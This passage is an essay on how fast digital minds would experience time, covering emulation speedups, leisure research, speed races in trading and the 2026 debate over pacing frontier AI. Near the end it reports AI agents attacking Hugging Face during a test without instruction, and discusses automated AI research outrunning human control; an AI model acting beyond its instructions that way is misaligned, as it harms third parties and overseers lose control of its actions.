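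Whether the user replies after ten seconds or a month, the model receives the same text and does the same calculation, unless the software includes the date. The wait leaves no trace in the model, so the model can't feel it as long. If we measure experience by computational steps, the wait contains no experience. Measuring by clock time gives the same result, unless a mind that has stopped can still feel pain or boredom. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would spend 2.8 subjective hours on a ten-second sentence only if it kept running while it listened.

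A model might still write that it had been waiting for ages. This would be very weak evidence that the wait had felt long, because the model learned from text by people, who often complain about waiting.

Some systems compute while they wait. An AI agent may check every few seconds whether a test has finished and write a line about it each time. If it has experiences, it could have some while it waits, but they need not be tedious. People can be bored or content during the same ten minutes, so boredom is more than the passing of time. Shulman and Bostrom list boredom among the mechanisms that limit human pleasure and that designers could relax in digital minds.

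The model also pauses within a reply, because a chip serving a single user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Anyone measuring the model's experience by the clock would have to decide whether to count the waiting. If experience is measured in steps instead, the waiting doesn't matter, and the model has the same amount of experience, if it has any, whether it writes the same reply at 43 or 981 tokens a second.

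None of this lets us convert a language model's speed into years of life. A year's worth of an emulation's thinking can reasonably count as a year of experience, because it matches a brain's thinking step by step. A language model's speedup factor only compares how long the model and a person take to finish a task, so a model that does a year's programming in a week hasn't necessarily lived through a year.

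## Deciding whether to want a faster mind for oneself

Suppose the researcher with the year-long project could become an emulation and run at 1,000 times human speed. If steps of thought are the right measure of experience, each clock day would give her 2.7 years of life. Her family, her friends and the physical world would continue at their usual pace. Whether she should do it depends on what she wants the time for and whom she wants to spend it with.

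### What speed is good for

Sandberg lists four ways doing something faster can be valuable. You can do it more often in the same period. You can finish sooner and use the time left over. You can get a result before some other event, as when a doctor finds a disease before it becomes life-threatening. And you can get a result that would otherwise be too far off to be useful, such as a weather forecast that takes hours to calculate instead of years. Each can be valuable regardless of what anyone else does, or only because it puts you ahead of a rival.

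| What speed gives | Good even if everyone is as fast | Only helps to win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More done | Writing ten good books instead of one | Sending out ten times as many job applications |
| Time freed | An afternoon with nothing to do | Extra practice before a contest |
| Results in the right order | Finding a tumour before it spreads | Filing a patent the day before a competitor |
| Distant results brought nearer | A cure in time for someone who is ill now | Launching a product a year ahead |

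Someone who wants speed for the reasons in the last column will probably be disappointed, because rivals can buy it too. The free afternoon is the only item in the middle column that is good to experience for its own sake, rather than for what it leads to.

All four gains are measured in clock time, and they look different to the fast mind itself. A book that takes a year to write still takes a year of the researcher's life as she experiences it, even if she finishes it the same evening. Anything that depends on the outside world, such as a parcel, seems to take far longer to arrive than before.

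She mainly gains more life, and only if calendar time would otherwise have limited it. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Branwen mentions R. A. Lafferty's story "The Six Fingers of Time", whose hero learns to slow the world down and dies of old age while everyone around him has hardly aged. An emulation has no body to wear out, but if Hanson is right that minds lose their flexibility, speed would fit the researcher's three hundred or so useful years into 110 days without adding to them. This helps her only if a war, an accident or the bankruptcy of the company running her would otherwise have cut those years short.

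Sandberg also warns that free time may become harder to enjoy. When people can do more with an hour, they lose more by wasting it, so they may keep switching activities in search of something better. He gives a formula for when switching makes sense, and a simple version of it suggests that the problem is milder than it sounds. Suppose that someone has ten free hours, needs an hour to find out how good an activity is, and then spends the remaining time on the best one she has tried. If the value of activities follows a bell curve and there is no penalty for switching, she should try four, which takes 40 per cent of her time. If she ran a thousand times faster, she would have 10,000 hours and should try about 850 activities, which takes less than a tenth of her time. A fast mind could therefore settle down if it counted its free time in its own hours, but it might never do so if it kept thinking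 of each clock hour as six weeks of possible achievement.

### Thinking alone and thinking with others

A mind that speeds up while the question stays the same has more time to reflect before answering. This removes a common reason that people who value careful thought tend to distrust speed, which is that having to answer quickly leaves less time to reflect. In conversation, people usually begin to answer about a fifth of a second after a question ends. In that gap, the researcher could think for more than three minutes, and in a ten-second pause she could think for 2.8 hours. After receiving an insulting message, she could write an angry reply, delete it, sleep for eight hours and write a better one, all in under a minute.

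But more thinking doesn't bring more evidence. Sandberg points out that an early choice can close off later ones, and that people will usually know more later. The researcher could consider a job offer for a subjective year and accept it that evening without learning anything new about the employer. She could instead wait a week before deciding, but she would have to leave the question open for 19 subjective years or pause herself until the week was over.

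Long reflection alone can also go wrong. Branwen notes that people seem to be worse at criticising their own ideas than other people's, and thinks this supports the theory that human reasoning evolved mainly for winning arguments. If so, 1,000 hours alone might leave the researcher with better defences of her first opinion. Friends whose minds ran as fast as hers could correct this.

Slower people would find it much harder to deliberate with a fast mind. Imagine that a woman whose mind runs about a thousand times faster than a human one has to decide with her brother, who is still an ordinary human, how to look after their mother. Whenever he raises an objection, she can prepare for hours before she replies. He may give in because he can't think of an answer in time, not because she has persuaded him. Slowing down for their conversations would help only a little if she went back to full speed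 in between. He might think about the problem for a few hours over a week, while she would have 19 years. To deliberate with him on equal terms, she would have to stay slow for the whole week.

She would also change more than he did. According to Sandberg, people and organisations have a "change budget", an amount of change they can absorb without losing their identity, and they absorb change better when it is gradual. In 19 subjective years, the researcher might change her politics, her religion and most of her tastes. She would experience this as ordinary ageing, but to her brother it would look as if something had happened to her in the past week.

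### A day at 1,000 times human speed

If the researcher looked at the ordinary world through a camera, it would look nearly motionless to her. A sunset, which takes at least two minutes, would last more than 33 hours for her. A ten-hour night would last 14 months and a three-month winter 250 years. In live music, the A that an orchestra tunes to vibrates 440 times a second, but she would experience one vibration about every 2.3 seconds, far too slow to hear as a note. A friend's two-second smile would last over half an hour.

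She would therefore need surroundings that ran at her own speed, and some critics doubt that anyone could provide them. In Freethought Blogs' *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), the biologist PZ Myers argued that one could not copy a brain and simply speed it up, because brains depend on timing. Some cells respond to small differences in when their inputs arrive, signals take different times to travel along different fibres, and connections weaken with use. In the comments, he added that without "a vastly sped up model of the whole universe", the result would be a brain running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank.

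The objection about timing fails for a simulation in which everything speeds up together. A commenter, Andrew G., replied that the interactions between the parts of the brain are simulated too. If one signal arrives two simulated milliseconds before another, it still does so when the computer runs a simulated second in a millisecond. He added that holding a simulation to real time takes extra work, because by default it runs as fast as the computer allows.

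Timing does cause trouble when the fast part depends on something slow. Another commenter, Marcus Ranum, had helped move an operating system to faster hardware and found that programs failed if they waited only a fixed number of ticks for a disk to be ready. An emulation connected to an ordinary robot body would have the same problem. She would tell her hand to close and feel nothing for several minutes. Ranum also worried that a brain without the signals it expects from a body might believe its heart had stopped.

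So Myers was right that a fast brain needs a body and a world, but neither has to be a copy of the universe. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, written at the Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes an "adequate" simulation, which gives the brain enough of the right signals to function, from a "convincing" one, which feels real. They thought computer games already came close to adequate surroundings, but that a person might find such a place confining and might need a convincing one for her long-term well-being. Taste would be hard to get right because the experience of eating also depends on texture and smell. But people often fail to notice when an object's length changes by 20 per cent, so many details could be wrong without spoiling the effect.

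Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating convincing surroundings in real time would take several hundred trillion operations a second. A figure of 500 trillion would add only 0.05 per cent to the computation for a brain that needs 10^18 operations a second, their figure for a model with individual spiking neurons, but 50 per cent for a brain that needs 10^15, the low end of their range. Running everything 1,000 times faster multiplies both amounts of computation by 1,000, so these percentages stay the same.

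Simulating company takes much more computing than simulating scenery. A simulated tree only has to look and feel like a tree, but a friend who can surprise, comfort and disagree with someone for decades probably has to be another mind. The researcher would need other people who wanted to live at her speed and could pay for it. In a small group, she might hear all of everyone's stories within a week of clock time.

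### Two kinds of stillness

Stillness can mean time without a task, or time whose pace is set by something outside oneself. Speed affects them differently.

The researcher could still spend an afternoon without a task after a speedup. At 1,000 times human speed, four idle hours would contain the same thoughts and take about 14 seconds of clock time. The risk is that someone else will decide how the researcher spends those hours. When Hanson suggested on Overcoming Bias that employers would want emulations to rest at very high speed, a commenter wondered "whether something important has been lost".

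*Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (1948), by the German philosopher Josef Pieper, suggests an answer. For Pieper, leisure is a still, receptive state of mind in which a person lets the world be instead of trying to get something out of it. A break meant to make someone fit for more work is part of work, however long it lasts. By this standard, the fast rest of a working emulation isn't leisure, and neither is a two-week holiday that an office worker takes in order to come back refreshed, because the purpose of the rest matters and its speed doesn't. Speed doesn't create leisure either, since someone who fills every spare hour with work would probably do the same with 1,000 times as many.

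A faster mind would find it harder to keep experiences whose pace the outside world sets. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has written for many years about how modern life speeds up, but he doesn't think slowness is the cure. In *Resonance* (2016), he argues that people need a relationship with the world that has four parts: something touches them, they respond and feel that the response reaches it, the exchange changes them, and they can't make any of this happen at will. Music, friendship, work and nature can all produce this kind of relationship. His later book *The Uncontrollability of the World* opens with the example of the first snow of winter, which nobody can make happen or hold on to.

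To the researcher, a real snowflake falling from ceiling height would seem to take about 40 minutes to reach the ground. She might find this beautiful, but she could not catch the flake or throw a snowball at anyone. The same delay would break her exchanges with people, because a response that takes hours hardly feels like one. She could have simulated snow that seemed to fall at the old pace, but if she chose when it fell, it would lack the uncontrollability that matters to Rosa.

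A defender of speed has good replies to this. Other people could control the weather in a simulated world, or its designers could leave it to chance. Musicians who ran at the researcher's speed could play for her, and she would have no more control over their tempo than a concert audience has now. Rosa's account depends on the pace coming from something other than oneself, and a fast world could have seasons of its own.

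The defender can also use Rosa's own complaint that people often fail to form a relationship with a book, a place or an instrument because they don't have the time. A fast mind could read slowly. It could spend ten subjective years learning the cello in less than four days, and have long conversations with friends who now meet twice a year because everyone is busy. Even the nearly frozen outside world would have attractions, such as watching a hummingbird take 20 subjective seconds over a wingbeat that lasts a fiftieth of a second.

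These replies show that a fast life could contain both kinds of stillness, but not that the researcher could keep the particular things she now shares with slower people. If her sister had a baby, the child's first year would last 1,000 years for the researcher, and a simulated season couldn't replace sharing that year with them. The loss would be small for someone whose friends and family all sped up too, and very large for someone who sped up alone.

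### What people choose now

Nobody has faced the choice of having a faster mind, so the evidence comes from much smaller choices and differences. People speed up recordings, choose whether to sit and think, and differ in how much free time they have.

About 85 per cent of the students surveyed for *Learning in Double Time* (Murphy, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) said they played recorded lectures faster than normal. In the paper's experiment, 231 students watched lectures at one of four speeds and then took a test. The average score out of 40 was 26 at normal speed, 25 at one and a half times and at double speed, and 22 at two and a half times. A later meta-analysis of such experiments by Tharumalingam, Roberts and colleagues (2025) was less favourable to double speed. It found very little loss up to one and a half times normal speed and a growing loss above that.

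This shows that people will speed up something when they want its content and don't care about its pace. But they are fitting more into each hour of their own thinking, whereas a faster mind would have more hours to think. To seem double speed to the researcher, a lecture would have to play at 2,000 times its normal rate.

The best-known evidence about time without a task comes from *Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014). In most of its 11 studies, people spent 6 to 15 minutes alone in a bare room, without phones or pens, and tried to entertain themselves with their thoughts. They rated their enjoyment at about 5 on a nine-point scale. When students did the same at home, the average was 4.35, and a third admitted to cheating by getting up or using something like a phone. In one study, 15 people who were free to read, listen to music or browse the web rated their enjoyment at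 6.87, compared with 3.20 for 15 who could only think.

Wilson and colleagues also gave participants a button that delivered an electric shock they had all felt before. Among those who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves at least once in 15 minutes, including one man who did it 190 times.

*Just think* used mainly American students, but *Cross-cultural consistency and relativity in the enjoyment of thinking versus doing* (2019) found the same preference for doing something among 2,557 people in 11 countries. In every country, those who did something enjoyed themselves more than those who only thought. Buttrick concluded in *Cultural Differences in Intentionally-Enjoyed Thought* that thinking for pleasure seemed no better than proofreading.

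It is much less clear that people dislike being alone with their thoughts. Fox and colleagues pointed out in *Is thinking really aversive?* that the midpoint of the enjoyment scale was labelled "somewhat enjoyable", so the average participant found it mildly pleasant. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had expected people to enjoy thinking much more, and that even time to prepare had not helped. But according to *Psychological and physiological effects of applying self-control to the mobile phone*, Alahmadi and colleagues found that people told to think about something pleasant enjoyed thinking more than those who could think about anything.

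People now seem to have shocked themselves more out of curiosity than as an escape. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, repeated that part of the work in four experiments with 254 people. In the first, 62 of 70 participants shocked themselves, although on average they rated the waiting period as slightly pleasant. People who only wanted a distraction should have chosen the mildest option, but when one of the buttons did nothing, 88 per cent still gave themselves shocks, many of them strong. In the experiments that recorded the timing, people pressed the buttons most often in the first few minutes, before boredom had much time to build. When participants had tried every kind of shock beforehand, somewhat fewer chose to have another.

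Fifteen minutes in a laboratory is also a poor model of leisure. The participants were told to enjoy themselves, which is a task, and Pieper would say that they were trying too hard. The results are more relevant to a fast mind that has to wait. If the researcher kept running at full speed with nothing to do while a friend finished a sentence, she would spend hours in something like Wilson's bare room, wanting something to read.

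In *Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being*, Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021) analysed records of how 21,736 Americans had spent a day. Well-being rose with free time up to about two hours, levelled off, and began to fall after about five. People with very little or a great deal of free time may differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran experiments in which participants imagined having 15 minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours free every day. Participants expected to be happiest with the middle amount, but the drop at seven hours largely disappeared when they imagined spending the time productively.

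These studies are about how to divide a day between free time and everything else, so they don't show that 1,000 times as much time would be too much. If the researcher worked eight hours of each subjective day and had three hours free, she would have the same balance as before, and more days. The findings do suggest that someone who accepted the speedup in order to stop working altogether should have plans for the time.

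### A speed one can change

Most of the losses described so far come from running at 1,000 times human speed all the time, but an emulation might be able to change its speed whenever it liked. Centauri Dreams (2012) describes a proposal by the physicist Frank Tipler in which an uploaded crew would slow their clocks during an interstellar voyage, so that the same people could make a journey of any length. At a ten-thousandth of human speed, a trip of 10,000 years would feel like one year.

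Hanson expects long-lasting changes in speed to require moving the mind to different hardware, which could be expensive. Short bursts might be cheap if the hardware can absorb the extra heat for a while. They would suit someone who wanted to live at human speed but occasionally speed up to get a few subjective hours to consider an answer.

With a variable speed, the researcher could slow down for dinner with her family and speed up again afterwards. If she did this for one hour every clock day, her family would see her daily, but she would experience more than two and a half years between dinners. To spend a larger share of her own life with them, she would have to give up most of the speedup. Amdahl's law applies here too, with time at human speed as the part that doesn't get faster.

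| Share of her own life spent at human speed | Years she lives in one clock year |
| --- | --- |
| none | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 50% | 2 |

Someone who wants to spend a tenth of her experienced time with people at human speed can average about ten times their speed over her life. Hardware that ran at a million times human speed instead of 1,000 times would make almost no difference to that average.

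Adjustable speed is clearly better than fixed speed for someone who controls it herself. She can reflect at length, play the cello and go to dinner, each at the speed that suits it, and she can slow down if she dislikes being fast. Her control matters a great deal, because an employer who could change her speed could take away her evenings. Even if she has that control, a friend could reasonably resent waiting for her to decide that he was worth slowing down for.

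How much time she loses by slowing down for dinner depends on what limits her life. If she can expect a certain number of subjective years before her mind loses its flexibility, an hour at dinner uses up one subjective hour, as it does for everyone else at the table. If the machine will shut down on a fixed date, she gives up the six subjective weeks she could have lived at full speed during that hour.

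## Deciding what pace a society should keep

The researcher might have to speed up even if she would rather not. If her competitors for grants run at 1,000 times human speed, she can stay slow only by dropping out, and each of them may have sped up for the same reason. A society can therefore run faster than any of its members would choose.

### When each side speeds up and both lose

Suppose two firms that employ digital minds compete every year for a $100 million contract. Each can run its minds at human speed or much faster. The faster firm wins the contract, and firms of equal speed each win half the time. Running faster costs an extra $30 million a year, including the cost of idle hardware and of mistakes nobody had time to catch. The table gives each firm's average earnings in millions of dollars.

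| | Firm B stays slow | Firm B speeds up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A stays slow | 50 each | A earns 0, B earns 70 |
| Firm A speeds up | A earns 70, B earns 0 | 20 each |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $20 million more by speeding up, whatever the other does. So both speed up and earn $20 million each, when they could have earned $50 million each if both had stayed slow.

With different numbers, the firms would have no dilemma. If speeding up cost more than $50 million, half the value of the contract, neither firm would do it. If speed also made the work more valuable, so that two fast firms shared $180 million, each would earn $60 million after paying to speed up, and both would be better off than if they had stayed slow.

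Facing the same choice every year can also keep both firms slow. If each firm can see how fast the other runs, it can offer to stay slow until the other speeds up. Breaking the truce earns a firm an extra $20 million in the first year but costs it $30 million in every later year. That pays only if the firm values each year's money less than 40 per cent as much as the previous year's.

A truce like this collapses if one victory settles everything, because the loser can't retaliate later. Sandberg points out that in such a contest it can be rational to run wastefully fast for a while to drive out slower competitors. He cites a model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows each of them down. The teams tend to neglect safety, and the danger increases when they know each other's progress. Firms can keep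 a truce if they can check each other's speed, but a firm that learns it is slightly behind may take more risks to catch up.

### Trading in milliseconds

Stock traders have competed on speed since exchanges began replacing trading floors with computers in the 1990s. Delays shrank from about a second at the turn of the century to milliseconds by 2010. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell without waiting for a person, came to dominate the market. Sandberg mentions an estimate that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

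Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) measured one of the prizes in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. A fund that trades in New York and a futures contract that trades in Chicago follow the same index of American shares. When one price moves before the other, a trader can profit from the difference. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one stayed about the same. Meanwhile, one company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable that cut a signal's round trip between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13. This is close to the game in the table, since traders paid for speed and the prize did not grow.

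Speed did help other investors, at least at first. A market is liquid if people can trade quickly without moving the price much, and a sign of this is a small gap between the buying and selling prices. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied a 2003 change that made the New York Stock Exchange easier for programs to use. The exchange introduced it for some stocks before others, which allowed a fair comparison. Among large stocks, the gap narrowed and quoted prices reflected new information better.

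That is good evidence for automation, but it dates from before traders raced over milliseconds. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) studied later London Stock Exchange records and found about one race a minute in each large stock, usually decided within 10 millionths of a second. They calculated that ending these races would cut what investors pay for liquidity by 17 per cent. Together, the two studies suggest that investors gained when trading moved beyond human speed but lose a little from the fastest races.

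### Price swings too fast to follow

Trading programs sometimes move prices before anyone can react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) that faster trading produced a new kind of market behaviour once people could no longer intervene in real time. Their earlier preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in individual stocks between 2006 and 2011, at least a dozen per trading day. To count as a crash, a price had to tick down at least ten times without ticking up and fall by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. The researchers found that crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than 950 were especially frequent, and took this as a sign of a market run only by machines.

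The proposed explanation, as Sandberg summarises it, is that many programs do the same thing at once when there are more programs than distinct strategies and too little time to process information. He also gives an example of how speed discourages checking. In 2013, the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped. A program that first checked whether a war had started would have been too late, and once the price was moving, it made sense to follow the price whether or not the news was true.

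The causes are still in dispute, according to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares such events in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, found that fast traders usually steadied the price when a single stock moved sharply, but that they made the movements worse when many stocks moved together. A fall of 0.8 per cent in one stock is small, so thousands of such falls don't show that fast trading makes large crashes more likely.

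A digital mind at 1,000 times human speed would have almost 11 subjective minutes to watch a market crash that lasted 650 milliseconds, so it could supervise the market in a way that no person can. But the programs it watched would react within a millisecond, or one second of its own time, so it would still have to act quickly.

### Trading halts and speed bumps

Exchanges have tried stopping the market when prices move too far and slowing it down all the time.

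The rules for stopping trading, known as circuit breakers, have a mixed record. On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The recovery began after software at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in an important contract for five seconds. This fits the idea that programs were reacting to one another and had to be interrupted, though nobody knows what would have happened without the pause.

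China's circuit breaker of January 2016 stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7 per cent. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended the breaker. A common explanation is that people rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. In the United States, on the morning of 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in stocks and funds made it harder to tell what some funds were worth, because traders could not price the shares the funds held.

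As Sandberg explains, a good circuit breaker needs a trigger that occurs in every dangerous case and in no harmless one. Price and trading volume are easy to measure, but they can miss subtler warnings, such as stocks that normally move separately starting to move together. The Chinese case shows another difficulty, which is that people who know the trigger change their behaviour as the market approaches it.

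Permanent speed limits are harder to judge. The American exchange IEX sends orders through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 millionths of a second, so that it can update certain prices before faster traders exploit the old ones. But a speed limit with exceptions can shift the advantage to whoever is exempt. In 2015, the Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds that some orders could avoid. Haoming Chen and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that dealers on Alpha benefited, but liquidity in the Canadian market as a whole got worse.

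Budish and his colleagues proposed removing the reward for speed instead. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and carry them all out together at one price. Arriving a millionth of a second sooner would rarely matter, so traders would have to compete on price. An exchange can enforce this rule because every order on it passes through its own computers, but few other races have a single point of control like that.

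### Why saved time gets used up

Competition also affects the hours that technology is supposed to save. *Social Acceleration* (2005), by the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, distinguishes three kinds of speeding up. Technology makes travel, communication and production faster. Society changes faster, so skills, jobs and customs go out of date sooner. And people try to do more in each hour.

Rosa argues that the first and third can occur together because the amount people do can grow faster than the speed at which they do it. Otherwise, faster technology would leave them with more free time. Suppose ten letters take two hours to write, and email halves the time for each message. Someone who still writes ten saves an hour, but someone who now writes forty spends four hours on them.

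Rosa thinks the three kinds of acceleration reinforce one another. New technology changes how people work and live, they hurry to keep up, and so they want more technology to save time. He compares modern life to a slope that is sliding downwards, which people have to keep climbing to stay in the same place. He also thinks people try to fit more experiences into their lives because they know they will die. If he is right, speeding up minds would not by itself give anyone more free time in a subjective day. A worker running at 1,000 times human speed could answer 1,000 times as many messages in an hour, but might also receive 1,000 times as many.

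Judy Wajcman, a sociologist who studies technology and work, doubts that a general theory of acceleration can explain why people feel rushed. In *Pressed for Time* (2015), she cites studies of people's daily time diaries that show no general fall in leisure over recent decades, though many people say they are busier. She attributes this partly to the growing share of households with two earners, who have fewer free hours between them. Mothers' free time also tends to come in short pieces, often with children present. These differences don't show up in an average, and a general increase in speed can't explain why some people feel much more rushed than others.

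Wajcman also argues that a machine doesn't determine how people use the time it saves. Washing machines cut the work in each load, but households came to expect cleaner clothes and washed them more often. A mobile phone can bring work into the evening, or let a parent leave the office early and stay reachable.

Wajcman's evidence counts against the simple claim that technology leaves everyone with less free time. Rosa's arithmetic still holds, because he claims only that free time shrinks when demands grow faster than speed does. Wajcman's point is that whether demands grow depends largely on who sets them. For a digital mind, that might be the mind itself, an employer, or rivals whom neither of them controls.

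### Slow laws and fast events

Sandberg describes society as a set of layers that change at different speeds. Fashions change fastest, followed by social norms, then policies and laws, and finally constitutions. The slow layers are meant to be slow, so that people can plan around a law that will probably still be in force next year, and legislators can watch how it works before they change it. People in a slower layer lose control of the faster layer below it when that layer changes too quickly for them to understand. Sandberg suggests that this contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators did not understand the new financial products they were supposed to oversee.

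Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. A parliament would seem much slower than that to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, which would live through 4,000 years between elections held every four years. Elections held every four of its own years would be 35 hours apart, too close together for humans to follow a campaign.

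Old empires had a similar problem with distance. If a province could revolt and dig in before troops arrived from the capital, the emperor had to give local governors the power to act. A society of mixed speeds could likewise let fast communities run their own affairs at their own speed, but make decisions that affect everyone slowly enough for people to follow. As with a distant province, the risk is that a fast community could break away before anyone else noticed.

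Governments have to wait for evidence too, however quickly they think. Sandberg cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to change but people don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Faster thinking may help governments anticipate the effects, but they can't see how a custom will look after a generation has grown up with it until that generation has.

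Early mistakes matter most when nobody can undo them, as when a government publishes a dangerous formula or burns a fuel reserve that it could have used later for something better.

But waiting can also be dangerous. Sandberg uses Bostrom's distinction between a "state risk", which continues as long as the world stays in some state, and a "transition risk", which comes from changing that state. Suppose the world now faces a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and a risky change would remove that danger. Another year of preparation is then worthwhile only if it makes the change safer by more than about half a percentage point.

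Governments can speed up some of their own work, because computers can already process applications and apply clear rules. Sandberg worries that officials will then favour whatever computers do well over the slow work that needs judgement, and that people will find the decisions opaque and stop accepting them.

### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that people would have too little time for "extended deliberation" about the results.

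"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" begins with a scenario in which everything since 1925 happened ten times faster. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

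If people had also sped up tenfold, history would have gone the same way in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes at its actual historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would still have to decide what to do with each invention, but they would understand less about it.

Their forecast rests on how quickly the research done by AI could grow. They estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. AI work could therefore grow 25-fold each year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. If AI systems came to do as much research as people do, total research effort would grow 13-fold over the following year.

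Hanson's objection that progress grows more like the square root of effort weakens this argument less than one might expect. The square root of 13 is only 3.6, but another year of growth at the same rate would bring total effort to over 300 times its starting level, and the square root of that is more than 17. The larger doubts are whether effort can keep growing at that rate and how often researchers would have to wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development and particle physics to speed up less than mathematics.

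AI could speed up deliberation too, by explaining proposals, looking for their flaws and negotiating the details without tiring. There is some evidence that it can help groups deliberate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, 2024), a language model drafted a joint statement from the opinions of people who disagreed, then revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and their groups ended up less divided.

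MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that advisers might help a great deal, but expect human brains and institutional timetables to remain the limit. Voters would still have to read the advisers' summaries, argue about them and get used to the idea of losing. If they hand over that part as well, they may get a good decision without having deliberated. Societies will also have to make some decisions before anyone has an adviser worth trusting. Others, such as agreements to share power, will be much harder to make once one side has pulled ahead.

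### The dispute over AI's pace in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people inside AI companies shared this worry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down, as in the race game. By one count, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

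The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a pace. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it asked only for the means to slow down later, which let people sign without agreeing on whether it was time to do so. Some news reports misread it as a demand for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software site Hugging Face during a test without being told to. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for safety research, and that the public also needed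 time to deliberate. When others called for a pause in 2023, he had seen little use for the extra time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

Under his plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then agree on limits, and afterwards try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. In terms of the game, the evaluators come first because nobody can keep a truce without seeing what the other side does. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported support from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who promised to admit evaluators as well. Altman had said in July that any slowdown must not feel like collusion between companies or let them capture their regulators, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security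 scare* (2026).

Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO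 Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, used the time partly to fix over 18,000 security problems.

Critics who want a much slower pace found this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that once AI improves itself, it needs six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two Amodei asked for. Both totals are upper limits because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait.

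Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even two years would not be enough to make superintelligent AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that this will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI's benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

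Amodei's own numbers partly support Lifland. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of 12 to 18 months would use up that lead unless China slowed down too or restrictions on chip sales to China lengthened the lead.

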